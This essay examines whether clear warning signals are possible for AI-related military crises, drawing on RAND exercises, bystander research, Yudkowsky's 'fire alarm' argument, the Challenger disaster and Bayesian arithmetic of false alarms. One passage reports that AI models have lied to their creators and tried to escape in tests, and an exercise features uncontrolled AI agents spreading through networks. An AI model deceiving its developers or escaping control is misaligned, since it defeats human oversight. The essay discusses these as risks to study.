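# Whether unambiguous warning signals can exist for AI-related military crises

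## What counts as an AI-related military crisis and what a warning must do

An AI-related military crisis is a confrontation between states that arises from artificial intelligence and carries a risk of force. One state may fear a rival's progress in AI, an AI system may do something that looks like an attack, or an AI that a military relies on to watch for attacks and advise commanders may make a mistake. In each case, a government has to decide, on the evidence it has, whether to escalate by making the confrontation more violent or wider. A warning signal is an observation that changes how likely a danger looks, early enough to act on. Whether any such signal could be clear enough to settle whether the danger is real is an open question, and the answer may well differ from one kind of crisis to another.

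Suppose the head of an intelligence service tells the cabinet that a rival nuclear power may be a few months from an AI system that can design its own successors. The evidence is a large purchase of chips, a group of well-known researchers who have stopped publishing, and one human source who has been right before. Each item could have an innocent explanation. If the report is right and the cabinet waits, the country may soon face a rival whose AI improves faster than anyone outside can follow. Ordering sabotage or a strike could mean attacking a nuclear power over a false report. Nobody at the meeting can name an observation that would settle the question before the cabinet must decide.

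RAND, an American research organisation, has put people in nearly this position. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which players first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a US$200 billion programme to reach human-level AI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to human-level AI. The players found that they had to judge both the technical claim implicit in China's timetable and the American company's claim. The second claim was unverified even though it came from a domestic company that was asking for the government's help.

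### What the cabinet is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require the level of the most competent humans. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), also requires that the system be able to improve itself. Because of these differences, two ministers could read the same accurate report and disagree about whether a rival had AGI.

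Better tests would help only with developers who agree to be measured. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, found no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI and proposed scoring systems on ten cognitive faculties, such as reasoning, memory and attention, against a representative sample of adults. The protocol calls for secret test questions and an independent auditor, which a rival running a secret project will not provide.

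Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The feared route to it is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems build their successors through fully autonomous AI research. The paper's illustration starts with one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times the pace of a human. In theory, 10,000 copies of it would do the work of a million researchers who never stop. Even a process only ten times faster than today's would fit a decade of AI development into a year. These figures come from a thought experiment, but they show why a cabinet might think that a few months matter.

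The case looks less remote in late 2026 than it did when much of this literature appeared. In the 2025 collection, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Sarah Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts now think superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year. That same month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results for their developers, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*, although none has yet built a successor without human help. The leading laboratories also hold stronger models than the ones they sell. Outlook India mentions an unreleased version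 of Anthropic's Claude that improved a mathematical bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Chinese developers are also pursuing self-improving systems, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), and *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

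### Three kinds of crisis

The cabinet described above fears a rival's progress and must decide whether to act before anything has happened. Strategists call an attack preventive if it aims to stop a rival from growing stronger later, and preemptive if it hits an enemy who seems about to strike. Mueller adds that preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. He considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and he includes in it everything from missile strikes on data centres and power stations to cyberattacks, quiet sabotage and the assassination of researchers. The state that is ahead also has to consider such attacks, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that an American-led project prepare detailed plans in case a nuclear-armed adversary threatens to attack because it believes the project is close to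 a decisive advantage.

A crisis can also begin with an act that nobody can explain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise, run four times, in which a massive cyberattack hits the United States and the government cannot identify the attacker. About a week later in game time, the players learn that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through the world's networks with no known motive. The players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that guesses wrong may retaliate against an innocent state. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could at least give a wrongly accused government a way to deny responsibility.

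The remaining kind of crisis starts inside a state's own military systems, when AI helps interpret sensor data or recommend a response. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) lists more frequent false alarms in early warning systems among the dangers. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe a less direct effect, in which fast autonomous weapons shorten the time to respond and nuclear powers therefore have to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the launch decision itself, and suspect that weaker states losing ground might find such automation attractive.

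Not everyone is so worried, as the title of AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* shows. AI might also improve warning. SCSP's *AI For Strategic Warning* (April 2025) found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints but forecast that AI would become useful for tracking the indicators of conflict. jacquesthibs also recounts that, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary announced that both leaders thought humans should stay involved in military decisions.

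A real crisis could combine all of these. An AI agent might break into a military network while two governments are arguing over a suspected recursion, and an AI warning system might classify the break-in as the start of a war.

Still, fear of a rival's progress deserves the most attention because it most obviously lacks a usable indicator. An unexplained cyberattack leaves damage and traces that investigators can study, even if they need longer than politicians would like. A false alarm in a warning system concerns a launch, which either happened or did not. Progress in AI has no such event to look for. Kreps contrasts nuclear forces, which can be tracked through missile counts and deployments, with advances in AI, which sit in datasets, private code and private computing clusters. Rendall and colleagues likewise describe AI as a technology that is hard to count.

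Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it may be technically impossible for AI to give one country decisive power over the rest, but adversaries may still take extreme preventive action if they perceive the threat as severe enough. A milder version of this fear already exists in Washington. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the last year, but people still worry about a secret Chinese advantage that the benchmarks do not capture, which is hard to refute with more benchmarks.

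### Four tests for a clear signal

People who disagree about whether an unambiguous warning is possible often mean different things by "unambiguous." A signal would have to pass four tests to settle a crisis between states.

1. It appears almost only when the danger is real.
2. It comes in time.
3. Other parties can check it.
4. Everyone knows that everyone has seen it.

The test of whether a signal appears only with the danger concerns two errors, false alarms (warnings without a danger) and misses (dangers without a warning). How much a signal should change a cabinet's view depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the danger is real than if it is not. It also depends on the base rate, which is how likely the danger was before the signal came. A minister who shares Kreps's estimate of 15 to 30 years and a minister who believes Croxton's experts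 start from very different base rates, so the same intelligence report should leave them with different estimates of the danger, even if both reason well.

How much warning time is enough depends on the response. Half an hour may be enough to get bombers into the air, but not to negotiate a treaty.

Checking matters because a state that acts on evidence only it holds must ask everyone else to take its word, and the accused can deny the charge. Verification is a set of procedures by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A state can also volunteer evidence about itself through a costly signal, an act whose drawbacks would deter a state with hostile plans from imitating it.

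The last test is whether a warning creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. If two governments hold the same satellite photograph but neither knows that the other has it, each can go on behaving as if the photograph did not exist. In debates about AI risk, a "fire alarm" is a public signal that makes it socially acceptable to act on a danger many people already suspect. Deterrence also depends on shared awareness. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that rivals deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such a threat can restrain only those who know about it.

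A ballistic missile in flight meets some of these tests better than others. Satellites can see the heat of its engine soon after launch, and few other things look like it, although a space rocket or a test flight may at first. The signal therefore does well, though not perfectly, on appearing only with the danger. It barely passes on time, since an intercontinental flight lasts about half an hour. It does moderately well on checking, because states with their own satellites or radars can look for themselves but others cannot. Common knowledge is only partial. The attacker knows what it launched and has to assume that the target saw it, while allies and the public may learn of it only later.

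A new data centre has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses from the missile. Construction gives plenty of notice. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of the site, and the owner has often announced the project to investors, so its existence is easy to check and easily becomes common knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a desert compound for a national superintelligence project would be easy to observe from orbit. But the data centre fails badly on the one test where the missile is strong, because the danger lies in the computation inside the building, which observers can't see. The same halls of chips could serve chatbot customers, search for new drugs or run an intelligence recursion. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describe the civilian and military uses of AI as deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

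The cabinet's human source would not fully fill that gap. Someone inside the laboratory could, in principle, report early that the AI systems have started to build their successors. But other governments could not check the report without exposing the source, and because it would be secret, it could not be common knowledge. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, a forum post, adds that people will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, so even an honest, well-placed source might not know when it had come.

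Even a perfect report would leave much unresolved. Patell and Guest identify three things an adversary of the United States may be unsure of: whether AI can deliver decisive power at all, whether the United States is on track to get it, and whether it would use that power to threaten the adversary's survival. Proof of a recursion would mainly help show whether the United States is on track, and would reveal little about its intentions. James Fearon, another contributor to the 2025 collection, addresses whether AI can deliver decisive power. He argues that even AGI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence of disarming a well-prepared nuclear state in a first strike. A cabinet that agrees with Fearon could believe the whole report and still decide to wait.

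Even if a clear signal is possible, it might not do any good. The usual hope is that clarity calms people down, and Kreps defends a version of it. She thinks the danger is greatest in the uncertain period before AGI, when states misread each other's capabilities and intentions. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing, but they think war would become more likely if the rival's AI were evidently in the middle of a runaway improvement. Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Vague evidence can undermine it because frightened governments guess, but so can good evidence if it reveals that the chance to act is about to disappear. If the intelligence chief had brought the cabinet proof that the rival's recursion would begin next month, the ministers would have accepted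 the facts and argued about whether to attack before then.

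## Why people and organisations wait for an alarm

A cabinet with evidence like the intelligence chief's may decide to wait for clearer evidence. People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether clearer evidence will ever come. They usually start from the smoke experiment in Bibb Latané and John Darley's 1968 paper, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*.

Latané and Darley invited male students to an interview about university life and had them fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then drifted in through a small wall vent. The experimenters watched through one-way glass and stopped after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see. Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Another ten each sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only one of those ten reported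 it. Eight other groups each had three real participants, and somebody reported the smoke in three of those groups (38%).

If the students in groups of three had each behaved as they would alone, someone would have raised the alarm in about 98% of the groups, rather than 38%. A student alone had a 25% chance of doing nothing, so the chance of all three doing nothing would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%. The samples were small (the much-quoted 10% for students who sat with actors is based on a single report), but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

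Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about advanced AI, sets out the standard explanation for why people in groups are slow to act in a post called *Bystander Apathy*. Responsibility spreads out because everyone hopes that someone else will go first and bear the burden. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each person also tries to look calm while checking the others' faces, sees only calm ones, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Calm faces can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in an experiment by Darley and Latané in which participants heard someone apparently having a seizure in another room and could not see the other listeners. Those who believed they were the only listener reacted, on average, in less than a third of the time that the others took.

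Later studies support the general effect, according to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, but its size depends on the situation. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2005) in which a man turned violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%, so having a companion hardly mattered. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled the research since the 1960s and also found that other people's presence inhibits helpers less in dangerous emergencies, probably because people recognise those faster and more clearly. The podcast Skeptoid cites a study of video from real public conflicts in which someone stepped in about 90% of the time.

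People seem to wait for one another mostly when they can't tell what is happening. Governments might stop hesitating if AI ever produced a sign as plain as the large brute, but Yudkowsky thinks it won't.

### No fire alarm for AGI

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky notes that people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, although most alarms are false, but stay put when smoke comes under a door, which is better evidence of a fire. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, the alarm should move them less than the smoke does. He concludes that they stay because they are afraid of looking foolish. The alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so anyone can walk out without embarrassment. A fire alarm therefore creates common knowledge very well, even though it often rings when there is no danger.

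An AI milestone could not serve as an alarm, partly because even the inventors of a technology often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Everyone else knew less. While Fermi's reactor was running, a physicist outside the project would probably still have thought nuclear power was decades away. When a technology arrives depends on how much the best-informed people know, and a sceptic with average knowledge has no good way to find that out.

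Milestones are also easy to explain away afterwards. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they mostly learned that a computer could play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky took the 2016 victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go more seriously because its methods were more general. He admits that anyone could argue the opposite, and that we would need statistics from a thousand Earths to know whether a Go victory reliably comes ten years before AGI. Experts say they would believe AGI is near under conditions such as seeing how to build it themselves, finding their work easy and being awed by the machine's intelligence, but these are unlikely to be met before AGI exists.

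He also doubts that confident forecasts have much basis. At a conference where several well-known researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. One was that AI would not score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best scores were then between 50 and 60%, and within a few months a new paper reported 70%. A 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers also seems to show that forecasts are made without much thought, though the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, they gave a 50% chance within 121 years. A random subset, asked instead when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. But a reader of the essay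 pointed out that the first group had also answered questions about a series of ever harder occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later.

Yudkowsky ends with a test for anyone who feels too uncertain to act. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years imagines that everyone else on Earth gives it the same chance and agrees on the right response. If acting then feels much easier, other people's opinions were holding them back, since the probability hasn't changed.

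### How groups act without one

Katja Grace, who founded the forecasting project AI Impacts, partly agrees with Yudkowsky. Grace (2021) does not particularly expect AGI to come with a fire alarm, but doubts that fire alarms work as he describes even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was ringing as well, and the participant who sat with actors still stayed in the room. *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* (2016) tested this more carefully with 150 participants, who heard a fire alarm either alone or with one other person. Participants were less likely to leave if their companion ignored the alarm and more likely to leave if their companion walked out. The companion's behaviour should not have mattered if the alarm had removed all embarrassment about leaving.

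Grace suspects that fire alarms work mostly by waking people who are asleep, giving cautious people a reason they can cite for leaving and, in schools and dormitories, being backed by an authority who will be annoyed with anyone who stays. In another filmed experiment, people sat through an alarm waiting for instructions, then left promptly when someone in a warden's vest told them to.

Her larger objection is that groups usually deal with danger without such a moment. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and concern grows or dies down. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and national bans followed, but only because a few scientists had been worried enough to investigate. The scientists who first worried about recombinant DNA also had to persuade colleagues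 who opposed them until the end. On this view, besides acting now or sitting in the smoke until they die, people can watch the evidence build and correct for a bias towards looking relaxed.

Grace isn't sure that embarrassment explains the original experiment. Students who hadn't reported the smoke told Latané and Darley that they hadn't thought it was a fire. Some took it for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. These interviews are weak evidence, since people may not know their own motives. But for a government, it matters whether ministers are hiding their alarm out of embarrassment or have sincerely explained the evidence away, because a secret ballot would help only in the first case.

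Nine years after his essay, Yudkowsky looks right about milestones but at least partly wrong about embarrassment. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and that AI has since managed all of them without general agreement that it was. It adds that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, could have served as an alarm if enough people had agreed on it beforehand. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, and the disagreement continued. Yet people no longer need much courage to say that powerful AI may be close. Experts now say so to reporters, and no single event made it acceptable. That looks like Grace's slow ratchet. Yudkowsky could reply that he always allowed for blatant signs very near the end, and nobody can refute that without knowing how near the end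 is.

The ratchet takes time, so it offers limited comfort in a military crisis. Chemists and governments had years to argue about the ozone layer, but the cabinet with the three ambiguous pieces of evidence has perhaps a few months and cannot hold the discussion in public. Grace defends gradual escalation in general but concedes in a footnote that for AI, coordinated action will probably come too late.

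### Would a warning shot help?

A warning shot differs from a fire alarm in that the AI itself does something alarming, such as trying to break out of a laboratory, while people can still stop it. An AI does not need to be very capable to cause a warning shot, and even one that could win every prize in mathematics might never cause one.

Yudkowsky took up the idea with Nate Soares in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They recall that around 2010 people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI models have since done both in tests, and in the pair's view the world paid little attention. People dismissed each case by saying that the model did it only some of the time, that the scenario was contrived, or that the model was playing a role. Developers also have an incentive to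 play down bad news, even to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the evidence to get steadily more frightening as AI improves, because the damage an AI does would not grow in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. A superintelligence would not make a clumsy first attempt, so a weaker system would have caused the disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might say the world quickly needs better AI to defend against the next attack. Many experts thought a laboratory leak might have started the COVID-19 pandemic, but governments did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares mention one shock that did produce a drastic response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq,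 which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to.

They offer this example as some encouragement, since politicians who were ready might use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence. It is also their most worrying example for a crisis between states. The warning could hardly have been clearer, since nobody doubted that the attacks had happened, yet officials still used it to justify a war they already wanted. The players in RAND's cyberattack exercise would have had the same opportunity.

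Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism about governments may be too broad. The new American-Chinese channel for reporting AI incidents is at least a modest response. Their contrast between careful engineers and careless AI companies is also too generous to the engineers. They praise NASA for how it learned from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in January 1967. NASA traced the probable cause to particular wires near a leaking coolant line and went on to land six crews on the Moon. But in January 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

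### How organisations get used to danger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings failed in the cold. NASA had known since 1981 that these seals could come back damaged. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why NASA kept flying the shuttle by describing a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Engineers investigated each case of damage, found an explanation, and decided that the risk was acceptable, and they then judged the next case against that decision. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

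Much of her explanation depends on how the signs of danger looked at the time. Some signals were mixed, with good news following bad. After the damage in 1981, the next boosters that engineers could inspect came back without it. Other signals were weak, meaning they were ambiguous or seemed unlikely to matter again. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after record cold in Florida and had the worst gas leak so far. Some engineers suspected the temperature, but such cold was rare, and later that year a joint leaked in warm weather too. By then, damage had also become a routine signal. It occurred on most flights in 1985, and each new case alarmed engineers less than the last because they expected the damage and believed they understood it.

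On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was inconsistent, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. The list of damaged seals looks like an obvious path to disaster today, but the people in the meeting had seen the cases one at a time over several years, each with its own explanation.

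An intelligence service that watches a rival's AI laboratories for several years will see many large chip purchases and many researchers who stop publishing, and nearly all of them will lead to nothing dramatic. If a real intelligence recursion began with the same signs, experienced analysts might be the slowest to worry. Bringing in newcomers would not fix this, because everything would alarm them.

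Analysts look for trouble, but an organisation can instead wait for others to report it. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described this alternative in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), using "fire alarm" in a quite different sense from Yudkowsky's. They wanted to know why the US Congress seemed to put so little effort into supervising government agencies. Congress could act like a police patrol and inspect a sample of the agencies' work for violations. It mostly preferred fire alarms, meaning rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy. Patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well and miss violations outside the sample. With fire alarms, other people do most of the watching, and members of Congress get the credit for putting things right.

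Waiting for an alarm suits harms that somebody notices. People who live near a factory can smell its smoke, but nobody nearby would notice a secret training run. The laboratory's employees could raise the alarm, and a government might protect those who did so at home, but it has no such arrangement with the staff of a rival's laboratory. People who raise this kind of alarm also tend to want something. In RAND's other exercise, for instance, the American company announced its own breakthrough while asking for the government's help. A cabinet has to rely on patrols for news of a rival, and those who carry them out are prone to the habits that Vaughan found in people who see the same warning every month.

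### From bystanders to cabinets

Some of the bystander research should not apply to governments. An analyst who spots a suspicious pattern has little reason to hope that a colleague will mention it first, because reporting it is the analyst's job. The waiting starts with the senior people who have to act on the report. A minister who demands sabotage and turns out to be wrong suffers more than embarrassment, and each ally can hope that another will act first.

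Allies waited in roughly this way in the winter of 2021–22. The United States and Britain warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and anyone could see the troops in commercial satellite pictures. Several European governments still doubted the warning, partly because they remembered the false American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, later said that French intelligence had thought an invasion would be too damaging to Russia. The pictures didn't reveal Russia's intentions, so governments could reach different conclusions from them. With AI, a government may not even have evidence as visible as the troops were.

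Yudkowsky's test works well for a cabinet, whose ministers could ask what they would do if every ally shared their estimate of the danger. If they would then act differently, they should spend the next week talking to allies instead of collecting more evidence about the rival. The forum post *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI* draws on psychological research by De Freitas and colleagues to explain why this might help. People cooperate more easily when they know the right thing to do and know that others also know it and will act on it.

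The comparison with a burning building fails when a rival hears the alarm too. People who leave a building don't harm those who stay, and they make it easier for others to follow. If it became common knowledge that a state was weeks away from a recursion, its rivals might feel free to attack, and the state would know that they felt free to. Grace considers whether Hiroshima was a fire alarm for nuclear weapons and finds it hard to say what evacuating would have meant. Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. She adds that even if everyone agreed it was time to act, some would call for a serious discussion and others for nuclear weapons.

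Agreeing on the response in advance might help. Grace observes that someone who wrote a building's evacuation rules long before any fire doesn't look frightened when the alarm rings. She says societies could build alarms for AI in the same way, by choosing a measurable threshold and the precautions to take when it is crossed. But she also suggests that embarrassment may usefully restrain people who would otherwise take burdensome precautions too readily. In a cabinet, those people may be the ones who want to bomb a data centre. An office can tolerate a fire alarm that is nearly always wrong because a needless evacuation takes only half an hour. Before a government attached a military response to a threshold, it would have to know how often the threshold would produce false alarms.

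## The arithmetic of false alarms and misses

The rate of false alarms depends on how good the evidence is and how much of it someone has decided is enough to raise the alarm. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the 1950s for electronic signals, separates these two factors. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with glaucoma, a disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Readings below 10 come only from healthy eyes and readings above 40 only from diseased ones, but readings between 10 and 40 could come from either. A graph of how often each reading occurs therefore has two overlapping humps, one for each group.

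Suppose a doctor classifies every eye with a reading of 30 or more as diseased. The hit rate is the share of diseased eyes at or above that cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy eyes at or above it. Lowering the cut-off includes more eyes from both groups, so both rates rise. In a second example, about breast cancer, moving from a strict cut-off to a more lenient one raises the number of cancers found from 80 to 95 in every 100, but also raises the number of healthy women wrongly flagged from 20 to 50 in every 100.

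Only better evidence, which pulls the humps apart, can reduce both errors at once. Their separation can be measured by giving a test pairs of cases, one real and one innocent, and counting how often it picks the real one. Guessing scores 50%. A statistical rule for predicting which psychiatric patients would become violent after discharge, built from data on more than 900 people, scored 82%. An unambiguous signal would score 100%, because the humps would not overlap and a cut-off between them would produce no errors of either kind. CREATE (2022), a research centre that studies terrorism risk, considers this out of reach in air passenger screening, where the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

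An intelligence service also has a cut-off, even if nobody has written it down. It can report a possible intelligence recursion every time a rival buys a lot of chips, or it can wait until the rival's researchers have also gone quiet and a spy has confirmed the story. If it waits, it will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

### What one indicator is worth

A cabinet doesn't mainly want to know how often an indicator appears when the danger is real. It wants to know how likely the danger is, now that the indicator has appeared. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other, and it is simplest in odds:

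odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the base rate is 2%, the odds of a real case are 1 to 49. The indicator appears in 90% of real cases and 10% of innocent ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives 9 to 49, which is a probability of 9/58, or about 16%. This is far below the 90% hit rate because the hit rate leaves out the innocent cases. The table counts them for 1,000 situations that look alike beforehand.

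| Evidence | Real dangers | Innocent cases | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| One indicator | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Two independent indicators | 16.2 | 9.8 | 62% |
| Three independent indicators | 14.6 | 1 | 94% |
| One indicator and a copy of it | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The second indicator is as good as the first, but it raises the probability to 62% only if the two are independent, meaning that an innocent rival who sets off the first is no more likely than any other innocent rival to set off the second. If the second report merely repeats the first, it appears whenever the first does, whether or not there is any danger. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the cabinet should still put the probability at 16%.

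Most real evidence lies between these extremes. If the second indicator follows the first 95% of the time in real cases and half the time in innocent ones, it raises the probability to only about 26%. The chip purchase and the silent researchers in the intelligence chief's report may well be related in this way, since a secret but harmless commercial project would explain both. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, treat sources that depend on each other as a single source. Their method also requires analysts to reassess a source's old reports whenever a new one changes their opinion of its reliability.

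The weak point is the source of the numbers. Swets and colleagues recommend statistical rules derived from many cases with known outcomes, and they warn that such rules lose accuracy on cases of a different kind. Nobody has watched a rival begin an intelligence recursion, so the 90% can only be a guess. Analysts could estimate the false-alarm rate by counting how often the same signs have led to nothing. The base rate is also a guess. Given the same single indicator, a minister who starts with a probability of 20% should end at 69%, while one who starts at 0.1% should end below 1%.

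A nearly unambiguous signal, one that raises a cabinet's estimate from 2% to 99%, could give only about one false alarm in every 5,400 innocent cases if its hit rate were 90%. There are too few advanced AI laboratories to establish that reliability by observation, so confidence in the signal would have to come from understanding why an innocent laboratory could not produce it.

### When to act on a doubtful warning

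A government doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the cost of acting when it isn't, and C_miss the cost of waiting when it is. Assume for now that being right costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Acting is better when the second is larger, which rearranges to:

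p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The 16% probability from the single indicator is already enough to justify action. Swets and colleagues give a fuller formula that also counts the benefits of correct decisions and gives the same threshold when those benefits are zero.

This result is worrying if the action is a military strike. In the table, 98 of the 116 cases with one indicator are innocent, so if a cabinet followed the rule perfectly, about five in six of its strikes would hit a harmless rival. The cabinet would still be right to strike each time, given how it weighs false alarms against misses.

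But the rule assumes that the cabinet must choose now, and waiting for a second independent indicator is often much better. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as nine, acting at once in all 116 cases does 98 units of harm. Acting only if the second indicator appears does about 26, because it leaves roughly ten wrongful attacks and two misses. Waiting is better unless a real danger has about an even chance of arriving before the second indicator could. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a satellite alarm in 1983, had only minutes, but a cabinet that has a few months should usually spend some of them waiting for a second indicator.

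Attacking a rival that really was close to a recursion could still start a war. If a justified attack does five units of harm and a miss does nine, the attack reduces the harm by only four units, and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. One indicator is then no longer enough. Thresholds also differ between responses. Swets and colleagues suggest setting several on the same scale, so that a low probability leads to a minor precaution and only a high one leads to drastic action. A government might tighten security at its own laboratories at 5% and consider sabotage only at a far higher figure.

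Few governments would write down how bad they consider a wrongful strike compared with a miss, but their choices imply a ratio. A minister who would not strike when the threat is 62% likely to be real is treating a wrongful strike as at least 1.6 times as bad as a miss. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio they are using, or unaware of it. Ministers who disagree about whether to strike may agree entirely about the evidence, and they would find that out faster if each had to name the probability at which they would strike.

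### What an opponent changes

Patients rarely try to fool a glaucoma test, but a rival state has every reason to fool an intelligence service.

An adversary can hide the activity an indicator is meant to detect. If concealment cuts the indicator's hit rate from 90% to 30% while the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, and a sighting raises the probability only from 2% to about 6%. Seeing nothing also becomes less reassuring, because it lowers the probability only to 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for the original indicator.

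A rival can also bluff by faking the signs of a programme it doesn't have, perhaps to gain bargaining power. Or it can do suspicious-looking things so often that they stop being suspicious. Both raise the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 45% instead of 10%, the likelihood ratio is only 2, and the same sighting brings the probability to about 4%. A government that announces which indicator it trusts most makes it easier for a rival to manipulate that indicator.

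Egypt weakened one of Israel's warning signals before the war of October 1973. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes how Egypt had held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal since the late 1960s, so Israeli analysts came to expect a surge of troops there. About a week before the attack, Egypt called up four divisions of reservists, supposedly for that year's exercise, and then announced that it had released 20,000 of them. A surge of troops at the canal had become nearly as likely in peace as before a war, so it was almost no evidence of a coming attack.

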